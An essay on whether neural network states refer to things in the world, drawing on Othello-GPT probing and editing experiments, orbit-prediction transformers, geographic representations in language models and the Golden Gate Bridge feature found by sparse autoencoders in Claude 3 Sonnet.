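People might still find a use for such an output. They could look for the nearest human concept and accept that it leaves something out, or they could adopt the system's category by coining a word for it, such as "gloobish". If "gloobish" means "whatever makes the system's red light flash", the word is easy to introduce but we learn nothing from it. Cappelen and Dever want the word to refer directly to the property the system has found. We would then have to know what makes the system's output refer to that property, and human deference may not work with a system that has no knowledge to defer to.

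Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, objects that a strange category isn't enough to make a language alien. He compares such categories with Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. People may find such a word hard to learn, but like other predicates, it applies to some things and not to others. In Eklund's stricter sense of "alien", an alien language would differ in structure. It might have no names or predicates, or its sentences might have no conditions under which they are true.

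Cappelen and Dever also consider more radical cases, such as a system that redesigns its own maps until nobody can read them. Eklund points out that unfamiliar structure can be superficial too. "Socrates Plato" looks like nonsense, but in some language it could mean that Socrates is Plato. Eklund believes truly alien languages are possible, mainly because he hasn't found a good argument against them, but their possibility doesn't show that any existing system uses one.

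By Eklund's standard, SmartCredit's output isn't alien even if it means "bitcoin speculator, or high risk for some other reason", because that category, though strange, still applies to some applicants and not to others. If the labels anchor the output to risk, SmartCredit's sorting rule could be far stranger without changing what the output is about. The case for alien content is stronger for the system that searches for causes of early death, because nobody labelled its examples and so no human category anchored its output. Even then, people might fail to recognise a category they already have. The pneumonia network's rule might have looked like an indescribable pattern of pixels to anyone who hadn't thought to ask which hospital each X-ray came from.

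## A model trained only on game moves

People labelled SmartCredit's past borrowers, and those labels tied its output to something outside the system. Most of a language model's training uses no such labels. The model predicts the next token of a text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction can sometimes tie a model's state to what the text is about, even though it seems to tie states only to text. Their main example is a small network trained on game records from the board game Othello.

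### Learning Othello without a board

Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens at D6, the white disc at D5 turns black. White can turn it white again by playing C6. The record of this game is "D6, C6". D5 and the disc colours don't appear in it, but the colour of the disc at D5 helps to determine which moves are legal next.

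In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on records like this. It had eight layers, each with 512 activations per move, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Every token started as a random vector. The researchers did not give the network the rules or the information that C4 is next to B4. It learned to predict the next move the way a language model learns to predict the next token.

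One version learned from about 112,000 championship games. Another learned from 20 million games that a program generated by playing legal moves at random. Random play has no strategy, so this version could learn only which moves were legal. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

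Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained the network again on 20 million games, none of which opened at C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. On games that did open at C5, it still predicted an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time. Some positions in those games may have appeared in training, since players can reach the same position through different moves, but the network couldn't have memorised the full sequence of moves.

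### Reading the board from the activations

Othello-GPT might keep track of the discs, or it might use rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. The simplest kind was

p = softmax(Wx),

where x is the list of 512 activations at one layer and W is a table of 3 × 512 weights for one square. Multiplying them gives three scores, for black, white and empty. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The researchers knew the true board after every move, so they could adjust W until the probe matched it as closely as possible. They left the network's own weights alone.

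This probe did badly. It got at least 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, which was only a little better than the 27 to 29 percent error of the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then tried a probe with an extra layer,

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the seventh layer of the network trained on random games, its error was 1.7 percent. On the random network it was 26.2 percent.

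The random network is an important control because a short program can work out the board from the moves, and a powerful enough probe might do the same. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that Othello-GPT had worked out the board. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, which is why probes on that network did better than always guessing "empty", which has a 47 percent error. But the probe's extra layer hardly helped on the random network and helped a great deal on the trained one, so the trained network had probably already done most of the computation needed to get the board from the moves.

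Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the simple probe had failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white, while Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A simple probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly at its best layer. The simple probe for colours was correct on 75 percent, and guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game was correct on 61.8 percent.

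Because the players alternate, the pattern for "mine" represents black discs at one move and white discs at the next. To recover a disc's colour, a probe has to combine whether the disc is "mine" with which colour is to move, and a weighted sum of activations can't do this. It makes sense for the network to encode ownership, since Othello's rules are the same for both players.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the board in a form the probe can extract. It doesn't show that the network uses that information, just as a tree's rings carry information about past droughts that the tree doesn't use. It also doesn't show that the network's categories are the ones the probe uses. Li and colleagues' second probe, for example, could read colours almost perfectly from a network that seems to work with ownership instead. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*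 (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) treats a readout supplied by the investigator as part of the measuring instrument, so evidence that the system itself interprets its states that way has to come from the system's own mechanisms.

### Changing the represented board

If Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, changing that representation should change its predictions. Li and colleagues took unfinished games, chose a disc in each and adjusted the activations until the probe reported the other colour. Each adjustment was

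x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted and α sets the size of the step. They then let the network finish its calculation. If N moves were legal on the altered board, they compared those moves with the network's N most probable ones, counting both the legal moves it left out and the illegal ones it included. The average was 0.12 errors per position. Without the edit, the network's predictions would have had 2.68 errors by the same standard.

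They also tested 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games contain no examples of what follows such a position. The result is hard to explain unless the network applies something like the general rules to whatever board its activations represent.

Li and colleagues had to repeat each edit at several layers, because later layers could draw on activations from earlier moves that the edit hadn't changed. In one example, they changed the disc at C4 in the fifth layer's activations, and the next layer changed it back. The model seems to use the moves to correct its representation of the board when it goes wrong.

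Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left 0.10 errors on average. They could also erase a disc by adding the vector for "empty". They found, however, that the network doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it more and more often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer, before a probe could read every square correctly. Fewer squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the network probably uses both methods.

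### Why prediction might select for the board

These experiments show that the network's internal board state carries information about the board and that the network uses it. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the state refers to the board only if training also kept it because it carries that information. But the training signal measured only whether the network predicted the next move.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model has a proximate function, which is to predict the next token, and ultimate functions, which are broader things it achieves by doing so, such as describing a situation correctly. They argue that training can select states for an ultimate function even though it measures only the proximate one, because tracking the situation is an efficient way to predict the text.

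A network trained to predict Othello moves could store sequences of moves together with what tends to follow them, or it could work out the board position and predict from that. There are far more sequences than positions, so the second method needs far fewer parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière connect this with a result by Delétang and colleagues, that minimising prediction error is mathematically equivalent to compressing the data as efficiently as possible. The rules of Othello allow a very compact description of millions of games, so pressure to compress the records should favour a network that computes positions. If so, the network's states have the function of carrying information about the position, and they are in error when they don't match it.

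In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that this argument is most plausible in formally constrained domains. A game has a fixed set of positions, and every move is either legal or illegal. Most text has few such rules, so tracking the facts often doesn't help predict it. For example, to predict the next sentence of a horoscope, a model needs to know how people write horoscopes, and the actual position of Venus is little help.

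They do suggest one way prediction could reach further. A prompt may contain worked examples of a task whose standard of success lies outside language, such as matching colour words to colour coordinates. The model might then adjust its activations to that task while processing the prompt. This stretches the idea of selection, because the weights don't change and the adjustment needn't outlast the conversation.

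Even for Othello, the evidence of selection is indirect. Quigley and Maynard separate what a mechanism contributes to success now from the reason training kept it, and their own tests, on a simple simulated agent and on word vectors, provided evidence only of the contribution. The editing experiments likewise provide evidence that the board state contributes to the network's predictions, but not of why training kept it. Prediction error was all that drove the training, which suggests that training kept the board state because it improved predictions, but the state could be a by-product of something else that reduced the error. Researchers could test this by training another network with a penalty whenever a probe can read the board from its activations. If that network were worse at predicting legal moves, that would be evidence that tracking the board had reduced the error.

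It is also unclear exactly what training selected for. A network can predict the next move without distinguishing between different positions that allow the same moves, though the difference may matter later. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello records distinguish such positions. They gave every position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained each network further on 100 labelled examples, and looked at the labels it gave to other games, repeating this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that bases its labels on positions should tend to give different positions different labels across the sets.

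A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.625 at separating positions with different legal moves, but 0.458 at separating different positions with the same legal moves. A score of 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in all five kinds of network they tested. When they trained some networks to reproduce the whole board, the boards the networks got wrong often still had the correct legal moves.

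The same experiment tested for something like perceptual constancy. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should get the same label, just as a ball should seem the same size at different distances. Learning to predict moves improved four of the five kinds of network on this test, but not the transformer, which scored 0.703 with that training and 0.708 without it. The transformer may have relied partly on the order of the moves, which its activations also encode.

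A state that grouped together all positions with the same legal moves would be about the moves and not the board. Othello-GPT's states don't seem to do this, because a probe can read nearly every square from them. Vafa and colleagues also found that learning to predict moves helps with other tasks that depend on the discs. After such training, their transformer identified which colour had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent without it. These networks probably represent most of the board but rely more on the parts that affect which moves are legal.

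In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the game. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, and found that the learned board features were very similar across models. This makes it less likely that Li and colleagues' result was peculiar to one network. It doesn't show which differences between positions the networks use, because training on the same game could lead all seven to ignore some of the same differences.

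### Places and dates in language models

Language models learn from text about the real world, so they might represent geography or history the way Othello-GPT represents the board. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for such representations in the Llama 2 and Pythia models. As Williams describes their work, a linear probe could recover from the activations roughly where a named place was and when a named event had happened. Along certain directions, the activations for events were ordered by date.

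This is a structural match, like the one between colour words and colours. Williams counts it towards reference only if the model uses it, meaning that later processing depends on the relations among the states and the model's success depends on how closely those relations match the world.

Some evidence suggests that relations among activations affect what models print. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which adding a vector to a model's activations changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. This suggests that the model's processing depends on a regular relation between countries and capitals.

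It is harder to show that a model's success depends on a match with the world. A model that links Poland to Warsaw might have learned only that the two words often appear together. A model's map of cities might likewise reflect only which cities people mention together.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing this by pushing the activations for a city away from the values that fitted its real latitude and longitude. The models then became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams sees two problems with taking this as evidence that the models represent real locations. The models had learned only to predict text, so the experiment should have measured whether their answers were probable, not whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the map with the statistics of place names, which might better explain the models' success.

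Williams proposes an experiment to make this comparison in cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the common word pairs instead. If fitting the real capitals improved text prediction more, the model would be using facts about countries to predict what people write. It might start from the real capital and change the answer when the writer seems to know little geography. If fitting the word pairs improved prediction more, the model's "map" would be better described as a representation of how people write about places.

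Li and colleagues had already run a comparable test with the impossible Othello positions. Statistics from real games don't cover those positions, but the rules still determine which moves are legal, and the network's predictions followed the rules.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The argument from efficiency suggests that a network should learn whatever lies behind the data. Planets provide a good test, because the theory behind their movements is well known. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

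F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law.

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and gave the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

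Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system's planets, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. A much simpler program did well with the same number of examples. It received the true state of each system and based each prediction on the two most similar examples.

In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predicted forces. Five random samples produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. With the simpler program's predictions, the search found Newton's law every time.

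Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law. The five formulas are weak evidence for this. All five samples came from the same network, and the search always returns a formula, even when the predictions are poor, so the formulas may mostly describe errors. There is much stronger evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

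A possible reply is that the orbits don't contain enough information to work out the force. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit even though the force on the heavy one is greater. The network could predict both orbits perfectly without learning the planets' masses, which the simpler program was given. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and still didn't recover Newton's law.

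The test on our solar system answers this reply more directly. Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. The scaled forces depend only on the direction of the sun and the relative distance, and the network still did badly even though both follow from positions it had received.

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. They asked for the other values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most answers were poor, although such models learn from text that includes a great deal of physics. All three models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

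The orbit network could still have states about planets, despite these results. Kepler thought about Mars without knowing Newton's law, and on Burge's account frogs perceive flies without a theory of objects. The experiment is better evidence against the idea that training a network to predict data generally leads it to represent the causes behind the data. Ellipses describe orbits compactly, so a network can predict orbits without representing any force. Othello-GPT had no comparable way to predict moves without representing the discs, at least until late in the game.

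Another of Vafa and colleagues' results is harder to explain this way. They trained the orbit network further on 100 small sets of examples, in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. Positions and velocities do matter for predicting an orbit, so the original training should have encouraged the network to track them to some extent. However, the test measures how the network learns a new task from a few examples. The network's activations might carry this information even if further training doesn't use it.

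### What the record leaves out

In Othello, the moves and the rules completely determine the position. A program generated most of Othello-GPT's training games, so they had no physical discs and no position beyond what followed from the moves. Othello-GPT's internal state can still be wrong about the position, as Li and colleagues showed by changing that state. But no fact outside the record of moves could make it wrong, so a network that tracks the record perfectly will also be right about the game.

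Text doesn't determine the world in this way. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but the news hasn't spread, so people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that predicts "Warsaw" is still predicting the text correctly, although its answer is now false. If the model also has an internal state that is wrong about Poland, something more than success at predicting what people write must connect that state to Poland.

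## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT, and their simple probe failed because the network had sorted the discs into "mine" and "yours". Researchers can soon make a better guess with a board game, but a large language model might have states for almost any subject, and nobody can train a probe for every one. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a method that doesn't require choosing the subjects in advance. Their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

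In 2026, Rhee was still using the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in March 2024, as evidence that language models can refer.

### Splitting an activation into features

At each token, the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet produces a long list of numbers. A single number usually doesn't correspond to any one concept. Templeton and colleagues started from two hypotheses about how the list represents concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, by using directions that are almost at right angles and so interfere with each other only slightly. If both are right, the list at any token is roughly the sum of a few directions from a very large collection.

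A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns such a collection by copying the model's activations. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where x is the list of activations, eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i and cᵢ is a constant. Since ReLU has no negative outputs, a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

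x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a fixed list of numbers that the decoder adds every time. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖,

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the copy is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds a cost for every active feature, and λ sets the size of that cost. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

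Suppose the model's activations at some token are (3, 4). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce them exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. With the single direction (0.6, 0.8), it needs only a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training will therefore tend to create a feature for that direction if the model often produces activations along it. The penalty also makes the autoencoder's feature strengths too low, because a slightly lower strength reduces the penalty and adds only a little error.

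Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

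### How the researchers found the bridge

To find features for a subject, the researchers usually typed in a phrase about it and looked at which features were most active. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one they named after the bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The model therefore seems to have had states for the words and another for something closer to the bridge itself.

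The bridge feature also activated on text in other languages. The researchers tested it on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example they showed, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

The feature also responded to a photograph of the bridge. Some features respond to almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that were active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the strongest of the rest, ahead of two features for places in San Francisco and the city's phone numbers. The autoencoder was trained only on text, so this is good evidence that the feature isn't specific to text. It doesn't show that Claude 3 Sonnet learned to connect the text with the image from text alone, because the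 model itself could take images as input and had presumably been trained on some.

To check how well the label fitted, the researchers had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of the feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

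A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that naming a feature after its strongest activations gives "a false sense of security", because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this feature is active. Templeton and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, since the strongest activations affect the model's behavior most and very weak ones may mean little. A commenter on the post suggests ignoring activations below about half the maximum. That would make the label more accurate, but the model's later layers still receive the weak activations, so the label would describe only part of what the model uses.

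It is harder to measure how often the feature fails to activate when it should. The Wikipedia sentences are only a basic check, because each names the bridge in its own language. The photograph is a better test of whether the feature can respond without the name.

### What happened when they turned it up

Researchers can also set a feature's strength while the model is running, which they call clamping. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* publicly described the same effect, in which the model's answers start to focus on the bridge. The label came from texts in which the feature was active, while the experiment used conversations in which it wouldn't otherwise have been active, so the effect wasn't guaranteed to match the label.

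However, a state could have this effect without representing the bridge. If a state only made the model more likely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, amplifying that state would also produce answers that repeatedly mention it.

A feature for addition gave more specific evidence. It was active on the names of functions that add two numbers, including those that did so only by calling another function. The researchers gave the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped this feature to five times its maximum. The model then treated the multiplication as an addition instead of just talking about addition. It answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

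Clamping a feature far above its usual range also reveals little about what it does in ordinary use. To find that out, researchers can set the feature to zero where it is normally active and see what changes. Templeton and colleagues did this with the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model correctly completes with "Sacramento". Its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" depended most on features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. When they asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the features for California and Los Angeles mattered little.

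The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active in the sentence about Sacramento. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most to the answer. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a feature can be very active while having little effect on the answer. The bridge feature's high activation on Wikipedia articles is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it to predict what comes next in them.

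### Four claims in one label

Someone who labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" could be claiming any of these:

1. The feature correlates with the bridge, so it is active when a text or picture concerns the bridge and mostly inactive otherwise.
2. The feature affects what the model says about the bridge.
3. Training kept the feature because it carries information about the bridge.
4. The feature refers to the bridge.

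Examples and ratings support the claim about correlation, as a successful probe would. Clamping a feature or setting it to zero tests the claim that it affects the model's answers. The evidence for both claims is fairly good for the bridge feature, at least when it is strongly active.

Neither method shows why training kept the feature. The experiment that made the model identify as a bridge is especially unhelpful because it set the feature to ten times its maximum. The feature presumably never came close to that level during training, so its effects at that strength can't have helped the model predict anything. It would be more useful to turn the feature off while the model reads ordinary texts about the bridge and measure how much worse its predictions become. Researchers with saved copies of the model from different stages of training could also check whether its predictions about the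 bridge improved as the feature appeared.

Training adjusted the model's weights, but the boundaries between features come from the autoencoder. The smallest autoencoder has a feature for tourist attractions, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel, while the largest has one specifically for the bridge. Both autoencoders describe the same model, so it isn't obvious whether training selected a state for this bridge, a state for famous sights, or a more complicated pattern that each only approximates.

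Some accounts of representation don't require a history of selection. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three criteria from Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and researchers can intervene to make the model mistake an input for one that has the property. The addition feature seems to meet all three, and researchers could establish this without knowing anything about the model's training.

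This makes representation easier to test, but it doesn't settle what a state refers to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a representation corresponds to features of the input data "(and hence the external world)". By writing "hence", they overlook the difference between a text and its subject, which Williams illustrated with out-of-date text about Poland's capital.

### The bridge or talk about the bridge

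Anthropic's announcement describes the feature as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, while the study describes it as "Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge". A feature for the bridge and a feature for talk about it would be active on nearly all the same inputs.

Researchers could look for a difference by varying the bridge and its name separately. They could show a model photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, another large reddish suspension bridge, with the right caption, the other bridge's caption or no caption. They could add a text that describes the bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay without naming it, and one that is only about the name, such as "'Golden Gate Bridge' has sixteen letters." A feature for the name would follow the captions and respond to the sentence about letters. A feature for the bridge's appearance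 would respond to photographs of both bridges. A feature that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge should respond to its photographs, whatever the caption, and to the description. The researchers would have to compare how strongly the feature responds in each case, since the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was also weakly active for similar bridges.

This test could distinguish the bridge from its name and its appearance, but it might not distinguish the bridge from the topic of the bridge. A feature has only a single strength at each token, and that number can't represent the bridge's length or colour, so the feature can't be wrong about them. It can be wrong only by being active when the bridge isn't relevant, or inactive when it is. So the best translation of the feature may be something like "this concerns the Golden Gate Bridge".

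Even so, a feature for the topic has a connection to the bridge itself. A text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and not the one in Lisbon, because of its connection to the bridge in San Francisco.

A practical task could show whether the feature does more than track what people are discussing. Suppose a user asks how to drive from San Francisco to Sausalito, on the other side of the strait, and wants only compass directions and distances, with no names. Researchers could check whether the bridge feature becomes active and whether setting it to zero makes the model send the driver around the bay. If both happen, the feature contributes to an answer that depends on where the bridge is, even though neither the question nor the answer mentions it. If the feature becomes active only when the model is about to print the bridge's name, that would be a reason to think it only tracks discussion of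 the bridge. This test wouldn't be decisive either, because the model could have learned the route from other people's directions, but so could a human visitor.

### Where the researchers' own concepts come in

An advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they don't start from a list of human concepts. Templeton and colleagues point out that researchers using one wouldn't have had to assume that an Othello network sorts discs by colour. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, the method still depends on the researchers' theory. Anyone who uses it assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. The autoencoder will return a set of directions even if the model represents something in another way.

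Templeton and colleagues cite a 2024 result from Robert Aizi, who reported that a sparse autoencoder trained on an Othello network found only 9 of 180 features of the board. A simple probe can read nearly every square of the board from Othello-GPT, so Aizi's result suggests that autoencoders can miss information that a network has.

The features found also depend on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest one had a single feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two more specific features, and the largest had eleven. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 percent of them. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept usually got its own feature only if it was common enough in the text. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion active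 features. The model may still have a concept that lacks its own feature, because several features can pick it out together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

These comparisons show that the features depend on how finely the autoencoder divides the activations, but not how much they depend on chance. Researchers could test this by training two autoencoders of the same size on the same model, starting from different random weights, and comparing their features. If the bridge feature appeared in only one, it would be hard to treat it as a part of the model that the researchers had discovered. Even if it appeared in both, it could still reflect assumptions that the autoencoders shared.

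Human concepts enter most obviously when someone labels a feature. The researchers searched for features using their own phrases, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge", so they were most likely to find features for things they could already name. They couldn't describe millions of features by hand, so they also used Claude models to write descriptions. In one test, Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict their activations on new text. It did significantly better with the features. This suggests that the features are easier to describe than neurons, but not that each description is right. The researchers had picked the bridge feature as an example partly because it was easy to interpret.

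Using one language model to label another may also hide some mistakes. Claude 3 Opus had learned from human writing and came from the same company as the model it was describing. If both models confused the bridge with texts about it, the ratings wouldn't show this. Templeton and colleagues checked some of the ratings by hand, but a person reading the same texts might also miss the confusion.

### Concepts that people lack

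Another feature is labeled "transit infrastructure". It responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but also to wormholes, and weakly to instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts together. Those weak activations may be noise, or the feature may represent something like a way through an obstacle, and "transit infrastructure" is only the closest familiar phrase.

If so, people can understand the model's category once someone describes it, although no single word fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more general Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They argue that attempts to explain networks by their internal mechanisms can't succeed unless the principle is true. Their argument gives researchers a reason to hope that it's true, but no evidence that it is. Some of a model's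 categories might be as hard to describe as the alien contents that Cappelen and Dever imagine.

People have to notice that they are missing such a category before they can try to understand it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. When she goes down into the ocean, both shrink, and she can't make sense of this because she has no concept of depth.

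Their measure compares two human concepts with a direction that an autoencoder has found. Let Z be the similarity between the two human concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be the similarity of each one to the machine's direction. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

Suppose Z is −0.6, because one of the traveller's two distances usually grows as the other shrinks. If the machine's direction stands for depth, S₁ and S₂ might be −0.5 and −0.4, since both distances shrink as depth increases. Their product is +0.2, which has the opposite sign from Z, so the concepts are frustrated to a degree of 0.2.

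Parisini and colleagues found that detecting frustration depended on how they measured similarity. They simulated a task in which a model predicts whether a treasure is within a certain distance, on either a round Earth or a flat one. In 50 simulations of each, frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth when they weighted each direction by its effect on the model's prediction (p = 0.0054), but the difference was not significant without this weighting (p = 0.118). They also report detecting frustration in real language and image tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how a model's other concepts were related.

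They call frustration a contradiction, which seems too strong. If three people share a cake, a bigger slice for one tends to mean smaller slices for the other two, so the three amounts are all negatively related to each other. Nobody finds the cake puzzling, though it has the same pattern as the traveller's case. Frustration is better seen as a hint that something relevant may be missing.

The measure also doesn't identify the missing concept. In the simulation, the researchers knew that it was depth because they had put it there. With a real model, they would have an unnamed direction and would have to work out what it tracks from examples and interventions, as with any other feature. Depth is also translatable, since the traveller could learn the concept from anyone who has it. A machine concept that no human could learn might produce the same warning, but the measure wouldn't distinguish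 it from one that people hadn't thought of yet.

### Reference as a profile

Asking whether one feature is connected to one bridge, as we have so far, is too simple if reference depends on a whole profile, as Rhee thinks. Rhee defines a referential profile as an organised set of ways of using an expression, including the descriptions that go with it, the conclusions people draw from it, the things they distinguish it from and the corrections they accept. People use only part of a profile at a time. "Paris" brings up the capital of France in a conversation about governments, and may bring up the Louvre in one about art. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge whether they are referring to Paris by what they can do, such as tell it apart from Paris, Texas.

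Rhee treats the Golden Gate Bridge feature as evidence that a model can inherit part of a profile from human language. The name reaches the model as several tokens, none of which stands for the bridge, yet the model has a state that responds to the whole name. He accepts that correlation alone would be weak evidence, since researchers might be reading their own category into the model. But turning up the feature changes the model's answers, so he concludes that the feature is part of how the model works. He calls this inheritance derivative reference and doesn't claim that the model has experienced anything.

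Rhee also discusses "knowledge neurons", which Dai and colleagues found in the language model BERT. These neurons were more active when the model expressed a particular fact. Rhee stresses that many sentences can express the same fact, such as Paris being the capital of France. If the same neurons are involved each time, the model has something more stable than a memory of one sentence.

The idea of a profile fits much of what Templeton and colleagues found. The features closest to the bridge feature are for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, and features for Yosemite and Lake Tahoe are farther away. The answer "Sacramento" depended on several features together. It would be strange to say that a model had a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge if it had a state that responded to the bridge but couldn't connect the bridge with anything else.

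But Rhee may draw too much from the steering experiment when he takes it as evidence against the view that the feature is only a pattern in the text. The model also had a separate feature for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", and turning that up might produce many sentences about the bridge too. Researchers would need to compare the two. If the phrase feature mostly made the model print the bridge's name, while the bridge feature also led it to mention fog, tolls and San Francisco without naming the bridge, that would be better evidence of a profile.

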